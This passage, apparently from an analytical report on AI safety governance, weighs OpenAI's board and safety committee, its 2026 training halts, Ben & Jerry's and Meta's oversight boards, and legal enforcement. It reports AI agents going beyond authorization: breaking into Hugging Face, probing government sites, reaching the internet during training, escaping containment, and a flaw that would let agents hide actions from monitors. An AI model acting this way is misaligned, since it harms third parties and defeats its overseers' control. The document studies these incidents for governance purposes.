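The directors could choose the chief executive but couldn't make employees work for that person. Ordinarily 700 people would struggle to change employers together in a week, but Microsoft made it easy by offering them jobs, the resources to continue their research and the same boss.

Microsoft's offer also meant that if the directors had held firm, they might have been left with an almost empty company while its former employees built the same technology inside Microsoft, where the nonprofit had no authority. Because they could leave, the employees had more power than the board, and directors who cared only about the mission had a good reason to give in.

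The employees' motives are hard to separate. They stood to lose a great deal of money if the share sale collapsed, many were loyal to Altman, and almost none had seen any evidence against him. OpenAI's directors had explained their decision with only one vague phrase. Publishing their reasons, or at least showing them to senior staff first, would have given employees some grounds for taking the board's side.

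Employees lose much less when a model is delayed than when their chief executive is dismissed, since they keep their boss, their jobs and probably most of the value of their shares. The directors could also give a specific reason, such as a failed safety test. But if the chief executive refuses to wait, their last resort is still to dismiss him, and every AI company's board knows that OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 and he returned within a week.

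Anthropic's investors and clients asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, that weekend whether the same thing could happen there, and he told them it couldn't. They saw a board that could suddenly remove a popular chief executive as a danger to the company.

#### Was it about safety?

The law firm WilmerHale finished its investigation in March 2024. As Stokel-Walker notes, it found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, had led to the dismissal. It also concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct hadn't obliged them to remove him. OpenAI published only a summary. The new board, which commissioned the investigation, had an interest in the outcome because its members owed their seats to the deal that brought Altman back. But Lightcap had given staff much the same explanation the day after the dismissal.

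Trust and safety are hard to separate, though. Toner said on a podcast in 2024 that the board hadn't known in advance about ChatGPT's launch in November 2022: "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter." According to Silicon UK, she gave this as an example of why she and other directors felt they had no effective oversight of the company. Directors who can't rely on what the chief executive tells them can't judge whether a model is safe, even if they have no objection to any particular model.

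Former directors also testified at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit that Altman had misled them, Gioino reports. Their testimony supports Toner's explanation, but it doesn't show that the board dismissed Altman to stop a dangerous model. The jury ruled against Musk on May 18, but its verdict was on his claims against OpenAI and doesn't settle whether the directors were right about Altman.

Jesse Fried, the Harvard law professor who studies mission guardians, told Gioino that the directors "achieved the exact opposite of their mission, as they saw it." Fried points out that Altman is still in charge, while the directors who cared about safety have gone, as have leading researchers who shared their concerns.

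Fried is right about who left, but the dismissal may not explain all the departures. Some of the safety researchers who resigned in 2024 blamed a shortage of computing power that may have begun before the dismissal. OpenAI also gained a safety committee after the crisis, and in 2025 two states made that committee's powers a condition of the company's restructuring. Fried compares OpenAI with what it used to be, which can't show whether it would be more or less safe today if the directors had never acted.

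Toner and McCauley drew a different conclusion from the same events, arguing in The Economist in 2024 that self-regulation would be unenforceable under the pressure of enormous profits and that governments had to take an active role.

### The committee's two delays

Kolter's committee has used its power far more quietly. Its proceedings are confidential, according to The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*, and he disclosed the two requests only when he testified at the Musk trial in May 2026.

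OpenAI announced the committee's power to delay releases in September 2024, so both requests probably came in the 20 months before Kolter's testimony. Both came before the halts of August and September 2026, so the committee acted at least twice before OpenAI's models had caused any public emergency on that scale.

The requests may not have concerned catastrophic dangers. Kolter told The Independent that the committee was "not just talking about existential concerns" but about every kind of safety and security problem that arises when many people use AI. Its remit would cover a badly designed chatbot that harmed people's mental health as well as a model that could help someone build a weapon of mass destruction.

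The two requests may have met no resistance because managers respect the committee, or because it asked only for delays that would barely disrupt the company's plans. To tell the difference, outsiders would need to know which models were involved, how long each delay lasted and whether management had already set a launch date.

### OpenAI's halts in 2026

OpenAI stopped far more work in the summer and fall of 2026 than the committee is known to have delayed. It did so because its AI agents had gone beyond what the company authorized in several incidents, and because tests suggested that Astra might have dangerous hacking abilities.

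| Month | What OpenAI stopped | How long | Who explained it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July | Research runs of advanced models that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet | Some code execution returned "fairly quickly," and other work resumed case by case | The company, in an unsigned statement |
| August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Altman and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki |
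| August | Its largest planned training run | Until August 28 | The company, in unsigned statements |
| September | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Until October 1 | The company, in an incident report |
| September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended | Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems |

#### The August pause

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for good results, can involve letting the model run code and use other software. A capable model may therefore do damage during training, before anyone decides whether to release it. OpenAI had been monitoring its riskiest training runs, but not every run in which a model used tools. The company used the pause to attack its own research systems in search of weaknesses and to extend its monitoring, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*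 (2026).

The pause is probably the best example so far of an AI company honoring a promise to stop. Fortune (2026) called it the first time OpenAI had paused any part of its development over safety, and said the Preparedness Framework had committed the company to pausing once a model reached the Critical threshold. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had always said it would act if "model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment."

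OpenAI also acted before it was sure whether Astra had critical hacking abilities. On August 7 it could say only that it "cannot rule out" them, but it paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A company that wanted to avoid a pause could have insisted on more tests first.

The halt was only partial, though, because some training and testing of Astra met the stricter rules and continued. OpenAI restarted its largest run on August 28, four days before it formally placed Astra at the Critical level. The framework allowed development to continue once OpenAI had specified suitable safeguards, so the restart didn't necessarily break the rule. But OpenAI, which wanted to resume, also judged whether the safeguards were good enough.

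#### Who ordered the halts?

OpenAI hasn't made clear whether its Safety and Security Committee ordered any of the company's pauses. Its statements of August 18 and September 1 attribute the decisions only to "we". They don't name anyone who ordered or approved a pause, and neither mentions the committee. Altman, Pachocki and Jain, who publicly explained some of the pauses, are all managers. They may not have made the decisions themselves, but the Preparedness Framework normally leaves such decisions to the chief executive or a stand-in.

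In July, the committee oversaw the investigation of the Hugging Face attack and received regular briefings on strict new controls that slowed research, and on their effects, according to OpenAI (2026). Managers planned to take the finished investigation to both the committee and the Safety Advisory Group.

The available evidence shows that managers briefed the committee on the controls, but not that they asked for its permission or that it ordered anything. The committee could still have pushed for the controls in private, and the public wouldn't know because its meetings are confidential.

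The committee's low profile may also have a legal reason. Its clearest power covers only releases, but most of what OpenAI stopped in 2026 was training. To stop training, the committee might have needed to persuade the managers or the full board.

OpenAI has given its staff a clearer duty to stop individual runs. If its monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. No director could respond that quickly. But the rule covers specific emergencies, and OpenAI can change it. It doesn't help someone who thinks the company is training a model it shouldn't build.

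#### GPT-6.1 Astra

GPT-6.1 Astra would have been the clearest test of the committee's power, because that decision was about a release. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* that OpenAI's own researchers had raised the concerns. The model had become more persistent in finishing tasks, and the company needed to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorized behavior. Jain said it "didn't quite meet the bar."

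Beaumont described the decision as a delay, while CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that the company had chosen not to release the model. Unlike a delay, which commits OpenAI to trying again, a decision not to release might be permanent. Neither Jain's explanation nor OpenAI's wording shows whether the committee was involved.

OpenAI's safety committee may not have needed to use its veto on GPT-6.1 Astra, because managers had already decided that the model fell short. A veto matters only when management wants to go ahead, so OpenAI's decision to shelve the model isn't evidence that the committee is weak.

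But it also isn't evidence that the company would be as careful without a committee. OpenAI's managers had strong reasons of their own to be cautious that September. Their models had broken into another company's systems two months earlier, and OpenAI had just disclosed that its agents had accessed government websites without permission. The harder case is a model that has caused no public trouble, is due for release in a week, and has worrying test results that only a few people inside the company have seen.

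### Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic initially took a different position from OpenAI. In mid-August it said its most capable models needed no pause as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios. But it did pause some of its training environments in 2026, separately from the six-week training delay it announced in November.

Anthropic's trustees can't order such pauses themselves, and a pause alone doesn't show that they pressed for it. Similarly, Meta's delay of a model in its Muse series is evidence of a safety board's influence only if a board asked for the delay. Anthropic's withdrawal of models in June 2026 was a different case, because the government drove it.

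### Who approved the restarts?

The decision to resume can matter more than the decision to stop. If managers can end a halt whenever they feel ready, they have time to fix the problem, but no one else has to agree that they have fixed it.

Under its own conditions for ending the September pause, OpenAI had to confirm that it had closed the gap in its network restrictions and carry out more attacks on its own systems, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. It also decided never to resume training the model involved, even after repairing the systems around it.

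OpenAI resumed the rest of the work on October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company counts the 11 days from September 20, the day of the incident. But it first stopped only the affected run and later extended the halt to its other advanced models, so most of the work stopped for less than 11 days.

Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents managed to move between systems, reach the live internet and communicate across barriers meant to separate them. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws they found, and that none of the agents had found an easily exploited route to the internet that would hide their activity from its monitors.

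Neither BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) nor The Tribune's report identifies who approved the restart. If the Safety and Security Committee approved it, OpenAI had good reason to say so, since an independent approval would have reassured regulators and future investors. But OpenAI rarely discusses the committee's work, so the lack of any mention is only weak evidence that the committee didn't approve the restart.

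The August restart shows why a second opinion might help. OpenAI decided on August 28 that its new requirements were good enough to resume its largest run. Twenty-three days later, another gap in its controls let a model in training reach the internet. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that the company's upgrades after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reported two pauses in three months.

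Outside approval wouldn't necessarily have prevented the second failure. In arguing that the training run was safe, OpenAI had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet. Part-time directors might well have accepted that argument, and they would have needed experts to test the assumption.

Some such experts have already examined OpenAI's systems. METR and Redwood Research, which study AI risks, ran a pilot review earlier in 2026 and found several vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had since patched every vulnerability affecting the safeguards on its released products. When the two organizations published their findings on October 22, three weeks after training resumed, they said they hadn't verified the fixes.

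## Would a board that nobody can remove work better?

Members of a safety board may hesitate to halt a profitable model if the people who want to release it can remove them. Permanent seats would take away that fear. Two boards outside AI development have come close to having permanent seats. In 2000 the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's put directors who chose their own members in charge of its social mission, and in 2019 Meta, then called Facebook, began funding its Oversight Board through a trust that the company couldn't revoke. The Ben & Jerry's directors fought the company's owner for more than four years and lost their seats. Meta's board has survived, but it has much narrower authority.

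### Ben & Jerry's

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in 1978 and ran it partly to promote progressive causes. By 1999 its share price had fallen nearly 50% from its peak, and in 2000 Unilever, a consumer goods conglomerate, bought the company. To get the deal, Unilever agreed to share control of Ben & Jerry's with an independent board.

Fried and Reiter, the Harvard scholars who coined the term "mission guardians," describe the board's structure and powers. The board had 11 seats, and Unilever filled two of them, including one for the chief executive. The other nine belonged to independent directors, who elected their own successors. Unilever couldn't remove any of the nine unless a majority of them requested it. The board had "primary responsibility" for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand. It could stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark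 in ways it reasonably considered inconsistent with the brand.

Unilever kept control of finances and operations. It also appointed the chief executive, who managed all the employees. The independent directors had secure seats and a veto, but no staff of their own.

This arrangement held for about two decades. In 2008, Unilever dropped a plan to close a Vermont factory after the directors objected, according to a lawsuit the board later filed.

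#### The fight over sales in Israel

In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that selling its ice cream in Israeli-controlled territory beyond the country's 1967 borders was inconsistent with its values. It would not renew the license of Avi Zinger, who made and sold the ice cream in Israel, when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive added a promise that the brand would stay in Israel under a different arrangement. The directors hadn't wanted that promise included and told NBC that the statement didn't reflect their position, but they didn't control the company's website.

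More than 30 US states had laws against investing in or doing business with companies that boycotted Israel. At least six ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. Zinger sued, and in June 2022 Unilever settled by giving him the rights, including the Hebrew trademarks, to keep selling the ice cream indefinitely in Israel and the territory beyond its 1967 borders.

The directors went to court the next month, but a judge refused to block the transfer. They settled in December with Unilever, which promised to buy almonds from Palestinian growers and pay $5 million to humanitarian and human rights groups. The board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, would choose the groups with Unilever's consent. In 2024 the directors sued again, alleging that Unilever had broken the settlement by blocking donations and social media posts. An arbitrator had already found that Unilever acted reasonably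 when it rejected Mittal's first choices.

#### How the independent directors lost their seats

In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands into a separate company, Magnum. The new owner amended Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, including years already served, which disqualified Mittal and two others. Magnum also required directors to sign its code of conduct. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign, leaving only Magnum's two appointees on the board.

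Ben & Jerry's articles of incorporation, the equivalent of a Delaware charter, still gave the independent directors control over removals. Magnum got around that protection by changing who was eligible to serve. The former directors have challenged the bylaw changes in court. In August 2026 a federal judge dismissed major parts of their case (Claims Journal, *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism*, 2026), but some claims about corporate control and money survived (Wells-Spackman, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, 2026).

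Days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's announced three new independent directors and said it intended to replace its charitable foundation. The new directors' experience includes civil rights, environmental justice and free speech (Mirza, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission*). Cohen said Magnum had no authority to appoint them, and a spokesperson replied that Magnum had nothing to do with the appointments (Nieuws.nl, *Oprichter Ben & Jerry's niet blij met nieuwe directeuren ijsmerk*). In January, however, Magnum had reportedly planned to choose an independent chair who would appoint the other directors.

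By late October the board had five members, presumably the three newcomers and the company's two appointees. Mint's *Ben & Jerry's founders explore deal to separate ice cream brand from Magnum* reported that Cohen and Greenfield were exploring a plan to move the business into employee ownership. Magnum would have to agree, but says the brand isn't for sale.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board hears appeals about what people post on the company's sites. Meta committed $130 million to the board's trust in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022. Because the trust is irrevocable, Meta can't take the money back. The trustees oversee the budget and formally appoint the board's members, who serve three-year terms. Under the board's charter, the trustees can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct, but not for a decision about content.

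Meta must follow the board's ruling on whether a particular post stays up, unless doing so could break the law. The board can also recommend changes to Meta's policies, which Meta must respond to but doesn't have to adopt. The board has no authority over how Meta designs its products, ranks posts or trains AI models.

This limit mattered in January 2025, when Meta announced it was ending its US fact-checking program and loosening its rules on hateful speech. The board later criticized Meta for making the changes hastily but couldn't reverse them. It could still decide individual cases under the new rules.

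The trust also protects only the money Meta has already paid into it. If Meta stopped contributing, the board would eventually run out of money without anyone abolishing it, so members may become more cautious as the next payment approaches.

Meta has had little reason to fight the Oversight Board, because a ruling about one post rarely costs the company much. An AI safety board could delay a product worth billions of dollars. The Oversight Board's survival is therefore weak evidence that a company would tolerate an equally secure board with power over its most valuable models.

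### Fried and Reiter's case for a removal right

Fried and Reiter think permanent guardians are dangerous, and that investors should be able to remove them if a large enough majority agrees. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A duty to benefit society is open-ended, so a company can't design pay or targets that would hold guardians to it.
2. Guardians who choose their own successors don't answer to anyone, and investors can't replace them.
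3. These guardians may give in to commercial pressure, as most critics expect. But they may also go too far, harming investors and bringing about the opposite of what they wanted. The authors call this combination "double trouble."
4. It happened at the only two companies where investors had no way to remove such guardians. At Ben & Jerry's, Zinger went from holding a license to owning the business. At OpenAI, Altman kept his job after the directors dismissed him in 2023, while most of them lost theirs.
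5. If a supermajority of investors can remove guardians, the guardians have a reason to avoid unreasonable decisions. Investors would probably not use this power when humanity was truly at risk. Few would oppose the guardians then, and those who did might fear public criticism or government intervention.

Fried and Reiter call the removal right a "kill switch." Their model is the supermajority provision in Anthropic's 2023 trust terms, which they expect companies that install guardians in the future to copy.

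They also explain why successful companies such as Hershey and Novo Nordisk don't disprove their argument. A trust controls Hershey and a foundation controls Novo Nordisk, and self-appointed people run both. But the trust needs Hershey's profits to pay for a school, and the foundation needs Novo Nordisk's profits to fund research and other causes, so both want much the same thing as other investors. An AI safety board with the power to halt work sometimes has to oppose what investors want.

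Fried and Reiter admit that a right to remove guardians makes them more likely to do too little. They also say they don't know whether it is good for society that investors can't remove OpenAI's guardians. Their argument is therefore more persuasive as advice to investors than as advice to the public, who would bear much of the harm if a safety board did too little.

### How well does the argument hold up?

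The authors found only three companies with guardians of this kind, and the three had little in common. Ben & Jerry's directors had limited powers over a subsidiary with a single owner, while OpenAI's directors controlled the whole business. Of the three, only Anthropic has a removal right. Its trustees are not known to have tried to stop the company from doing anything important, so its relative calm may have nothing to do with that right.

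The harm to Unilever's investors is also hard to measure. Fried and Reiter write that its shares lost almost $10 billion around the time of the announcement, but acknowledge that the company released disappointing financial results at about the same time. They also mention the chief executive's departure, but the headline of the Reuters report they cite links it to a "GSK debacle" and the arrival of an activist investor. The boycott clearly hurt Unilever through lawsuits and sales by pension funds, but how much of the total damage it caused is unclear. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes the paper discusses.

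#### Too much protection, or too little?

The Ben & Jerry's directors failed to end the sales because Unilever could transfer the business without their consent. If they could have vetoed the transfer, Zinger's license would have expired and they might have ended the sales. Their defeat may therefore be evidence that they had too little power.

Fried and Reiter could reply that a stronger board would have cost Unilever's investors even more. That is probably true, but the two parts of "double trouble" would then no longer occur together. Fried and Reiter recognize that the arrangement allows guardians to harm investors while achieving their mission.

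OpenAI's directors also had more formal authority than practical power when they dismissed Altman. They might have been more careful if someone had had the right to remove them, but that wouldn't have helped them keep the company running after a dismissal they believed was necessary.

#### When a halt is most expensive

Investors' right to remove a safety board could also weaken the board most when a halt would be most expensive. Investors are unlikely to organize a supermajority over a two-week delay, but they might if a halt threatened a year of sales. Trustees who expected this might object only when a halt would cost the company little.

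Investors keep most of the profit from a risky release and bear only part of the harm, so they might not hold back even if the danger were real, contrary to the paper's argument. Suppose a new model would add $50 billion to the value of a company worth $1 trillion, but has a 1% chance of causing an accident that would destroy the company and do $20 trillion of damage to everyone else. The investors' expected loss from the accident is about $10 billion, so on average they gain from releasing the model, even though the expected damage to everyone else is $200 billion.

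Large funds with shares in many other companies would bear more of that damage and might be more cautious. But all the investors would first have to believe the 1% estimate. A safety board is most useful when the evidence is disputed, and investors who disagree with its judgment may sincerely think they are removing an unreasonable board.

Fried and Reiter expected new share sales to dilute the stake of Anthropic's founders, making it harder for them to block other investors from removing the trustees. Instead, the company's stock-market listing gave the founders enough votes that they could probably block any removal on their own. Investors would then need the founders' agreement to use the removal right as protection against the trustees, and the founders are among the people the trustees are supposed to check.

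### The case for stronger protection

In *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers*, van den Hoek (2025) draws on the history of Ben & Jerry's to call for governance that protects a mission more firmly. She found that the independent directors' control of board seats preserved the company's mission much better than contractual promises did. Mission statements, general veto rights and caps on investors' returns offered little protection against owners with other priorities. She thinks Ben & Jerry's could have negotiated better terms in 2000, but that its fate was decided once it was sold.

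Magnum emptied the independent seats within a year of the article's publication. Van den Hoek may still be right that seats last longer than promises, since the directors kept theirs for 25 years. But the right to choose successors is much less valuable if someone else can change the rules on who may serve.

A stronger agreement could have put those rules in the articles of incorporation and required the independent directors' consent to any change. It could also have required their consent before Unilever transferred trademarks, and given them their own staff and budget.

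The law could go further and require a parent company to support its subsidiary's stated mission. A judge could then review a maneuver like the trademark transfer even if the contract didn't cover it. But the judge would have to decide what the mission required, which was part of the dispute at Ben & Jerry's.

The directors said their decision on Israel fell within their responsibility for the social mission. Fried and Reiter disagree, because the priorities listed in 2000 covered subjects like sustainability, philanthropy and ingredients, and the articles described the mission as "nonpartisan." But the merger agreement allowed the company's objectives to evolve, as long as they stayed consistent with its historical mission.

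A board that nobody can remove needs a clearer mandate than one that answers to investors. A mandate to "halt any model that fails these tests" is easier to apply than one to "benefit humanity," and makes it easier to tell when the board has exceeded its powers. But a narrow mandate could leave out a danger nobody anticipated. One compromise is to give the board lasting power to enforce specific safety limits and only a temporary power to delay a release for other reasons.

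### Protection that stops short of permanence

Suppose a safety committee has halted a model for three months, and the directors want to abolish the committee or replace its members. A company could make either step harder without giving anyone a permanent seat.

| Protection | What it prevents | What it costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed terms | Replacing members as soon as they object | A weak or unreasonable member stays until the term ends |
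| Removal only for cause | Dismissing members because of their decisions | Disputes over what counts as misconduct, and no easy way to remove an honest but incompetent member |
| Delayed dissolution | Abolishing the committee to escape a particular halt | A committee that has lost the company's confidence keeps its powers for months |
| Public notice before dissolution | Closing the committee quietly | Publicity, and possibly a fall in the share price, even if the change is sensible |
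| Consent from a court or attorney general | Insiders agreeing among themselves to end the committee | Slow decisions by people who may lack technical knowledge or face political pressure |

#### Fixed terms and removal for cause

Fixed terms work better if they end in different years, because the company then can't replace most members at once. A member who wants another term may still avoid angering whoever decides on reappointment, so a single long term would give more independence than several short ones. The directors also shouldn't be able to change the length of a term alone, and any change should apply only to future members. Magnum's nine-year limit might have been reasonable for new directors, but because it was retroactive, it ended the service of three existing directors at once.

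Whether a board member can be removed for cause depends on who judges the cause. In September 2026 Magnum filed counterclaims accusing Mittal of abusive behavior and of channeling about $350,000 from the Ben & Jerry's foundation to a nonprofit she had founded. Her lawyer called the allegations part of a campaign to intimidate her over her advocacy for Palestinian human rights, according to News India Times' *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Anuradha Mittal Fostered Toxic Culture*. The court hasn't settled the matter.

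An owner who decides whether to remove an accused board member can use an accusation to get rid of a critic, but the member's colleagues may protect a friend if they decide instead. An arbitrator whom both sides choose in advance would be fairer than either, but a hearing could take months. In the meantime, the company could let the other members continue the board's work and keep any halt in force.

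OpenAI's charter contains another limit on removals. According to Fried and Reiter, holders of two-thirds of the votes outside the OpenAI Foundation can remove up to a third of the commercial company's directors in any 12-month period. On a board of nine, they could remove three, too few to change the majority within a year. Fried and Reiter consider this a weak power because the Foundation chooses the replacements. The same design could suit a safety board, since investors could remove an especially bad member without choosing a more compliant one.

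#### Delay and public notice

Delayed dissolution is the most direct protection against a board giving way when a halt is expensive. If abolishing the committee takes six months, a company can't release a model before a three-month halt ends by abolishing the committee. Directors who think the committee is badly designed can still replace it. The committee's powers, budget and access to information would have to stay the same during those six months, or management could make it useless before it was dissolved. Its existing orders would also have to stay in force until a successor or outside reviewer had considered them.

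Delaying the removal of committee members works less well as protection for an open-ended halt. A company that expects to earn billions from a model may be willing to wait six months, and members who know they will soon lose their posts may seek a compromise. A longer delay would give more protection but would also make it harder to correct a serious mistake, such as an order that stopped a company from fixing a dangerous model already in use.

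Public notice is easy to give, and it gives employees, customers and regulators time to respond. The notice should include the directors' reasons, and committee members should be able to publish a reply, with only dangerous technical details left out. But publicity won't stop an owner who is willing to accept criticism. Greenfield resigned from Ben & Jerry's in protest in September 2025, and Magnum then changed the bylaws. Boursorama's *Les fondateurs de Ben & Jerry's envisageraient une opération* reported that Cohen later told The Wall Street Journal he could only try to increase public pressure on Magnum to sell.

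#### Consent from outside

A court or attorney general could protect a committee from an owner who was prepared to wait, by requiring the company to show why it wanted to end the committee and what would replace it. The court or attorney general would only need to decide whether the new arrangement offered comparable oversight, not whether a particular model was safe. That could still be difficult if the company's technical staff and the committee disagreed about the tests.

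Requiring consent for every change would be excessive. A company might need to replace a member who had stopped attending, or add an expert on biological weapons, and waiting for a court could weaken the committee. It would be better to require consent only for abolishing the committee or reducing its power to halt work, and to set a short deadline for decisions in ordinary cases. If the deadline passed without a decision, the committee should keep its powers. Otherwise, an overworked official could allow its abolition by doing nothing.

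For a committee that can halt releases, requiring public notice and a delay before it can be dissolved is probably the best compromise. This removes much of the reason to abolish the committee over one decision, and the company can still correct a bad design. Requiring outside consent to dissolve it becomes more valuable when a halt could last for years, or when a single owner controls the votes, as Unilever and Magnum did at Ben & Jerry's.

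## Can anyone outside the company enforce the promise?

Outsiders can enforce some of AI companies' promises, but mostly after a company has broken them. State attorneys general can sue over misleading claims, and investors can sue over a false prospectus. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it fails to follow its own safety framework. None of these powers requires a company to keep a safety board. In June 2026 the US government pushed Anthropic into taking two models offline, but it had to improvise with export controls.

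### When is a broken promise deceptive?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices, and state attorneys general enforce similar state laws. Under the FTC's long-standing policy, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. The agency doesn't have to prove a company meant to mislead.

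The easiest claim to challenge is a false one about the present, such as a company telling customers that a safety committee approves every major release when the committee hasn't met for a year. A promise is harder, because a company can make it sincerely and break it later. An attorney general would usually have to show that the company never intended to keep the promise, or kept advertising it after abandoning it. A slogan such as "safety comes first" is too vague to prove false.

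A court could check OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power against the company's records, but OpenAI has until July 2027 to keep it. Under consumer law, a court can punish a company for hiding that it dropped a promise, but can rarely do so if the company was open about the change. Anthropic would therefore have a good defense against a deception claim over its old promise to pause, because it published the new policy when it replaced the old one.

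The claim also has to matter to customers. Someone who pays $20 a month for a chatbot may not care who approves its release, and the company would surely argue this in court. But a hospital or bank choosing a supplier might care a great deal.

For a first offense, the FTC usually obtains an order requiring the company to stop the violation, and it can seek large penalties if the company disobeys. Facebook accepted an order in 2012 over its privacy promises, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated the order. No AI company is known to have paid an FTC penalty for abandoning a pledge to halt dangerous work.

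Florida sued OpenAI and Altman personally in June 2026. The state's Attorney General accuses them of releasing a product that encourages self-harm and violence while "falsely assuring users it was safe." The state wants up to $10,000 per violation, damages, repayment of profits and a court order restricting the company's conduct (PPC Land, 2026). If a court counted each of 100,000 misled users as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would be $1 billion. The case is about harm to users, but the same kind of law could apply to a false claim about a safety board.

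An investigation can be useful even without a fine. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Fifteen states also jointly demanded answers, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. A subpoena could cover a safety committee's minutes, which normally stay confidential, and show whether managers had warned its members.

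### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law. The defendants are the commercial company and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit whose board includes the Safety and Security Committee.

California alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested experimental models under strict controls and constant oversight, while missing or ignoring signs that its agents had escaped, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). That statement described current practice, so the state doesn't have to prove that OpenAI secretly planned to break a promise. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than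 80 times during testing, more than it had disclosed publicly. The state also accuses the company of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

The case also shows the limits of a subpoena. Bonta's office served one on OpenAI in September, but complains that it received little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If a company resists, an attorney general may need months in court to learn what a well-informed safety committee could have found out much sooner.

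California wants financial penalties and court-ordered changes to OpenAI's practices, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. The Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be at most $200,000, but it could be far higher if the court counted misled customers instead. A nuisance claim can cost more, because a court can make a company pay to remove the danger. Paint makers agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million to settle a California nuisance case over lead paint.

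Court-ordered changes could matter more than money. A judge might require OpenAI to prove that it can contain its agents before it resumes testing them, which the Safety and Security Committee may or may not have the power to halt.

The case is at an early stage, and no court has ruled on the allegations. OpenAI says the suit unfairly singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has found. It also points out that it published a technical report on the Hugging Face attack, commissioned an independent one and strengthened its safeguards. Those steps may persuade a judge that the company has fixed some of the problems, but they don't show whether its earlier claims about its testing were true.

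### What changes when a company sells shares

Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the registration statement, which contains the prospectus, misled them about something important. They don't have to prove that the company meant to mislead them. Directors and the banks that sold the shares can also be liable unless they checked the facts with reasonable care.

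If a company's prospectus said that a trust could freely elect most of the directors, but a secret agreement let the founders reject the trust's choices, people who bought the shares could argue that the company had misled them about who controlled it. The same claim in a blog post would give them a weaker case.

But a court judges a prospectus by what was true when it took effect. If the company described a safety board accurately and abolished it a year later, the prospectus wouldn't become false. Investors would have to rely on the general ban on securities fraud, which covers later statements but requires proof that the company misled them intentionally or recklessly. In 2024 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Macquarie v. Moab* that silence alone doesn't violate the ban's main provision on misleading statements. A company could still violate it with a half-truth, such as praising its independent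 safety oversight after abolishing the board that provided it.

Whether a fraud claim over a broken promise succeeds can also depend on how the promise was worded. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a fraud claim over Hewlett-Packard's ethics code, which its chief executive had broken, because the code mostly expressed aspirations. A statement that "our committee can delay any release" is much more specific.

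Investors who sue need to have lost money. If the share price rises because the company has dropped its safety committee and can release models faster, investors have no loss to recover. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates stock markets, can act without proving a loss, but its job is to make companies tell investors the truth, so it can't require a company to be cautious.

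### Laws about safety frameworks

Newer laws deal with safety frameworks directly.

| Law | In force | Must a company follow its own framework? | Must it keep a safety body? | Maximum fine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Yes, but it can change the framework | No, though it must describe its governance | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Largely as in California | No | $1 million for a first violation, then $3 million |
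| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | It must reduce serious risks, and companies that sign the code of practice promise to follow a framework | No, though the code calls for independent oversight | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's SB 53 applies its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The central requirement, according to the California State Assembly, is to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. If a company publishes a rule that it won't release a model after a failed test, and then releases one anyway, the attorney general can seek a fine. Regulators can't halt the release under either California's law or New York's. *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*, an article on Just Security, makes this point and describes both as disclosure laws, though California's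 also requires companies to follow the frameworks they publish.

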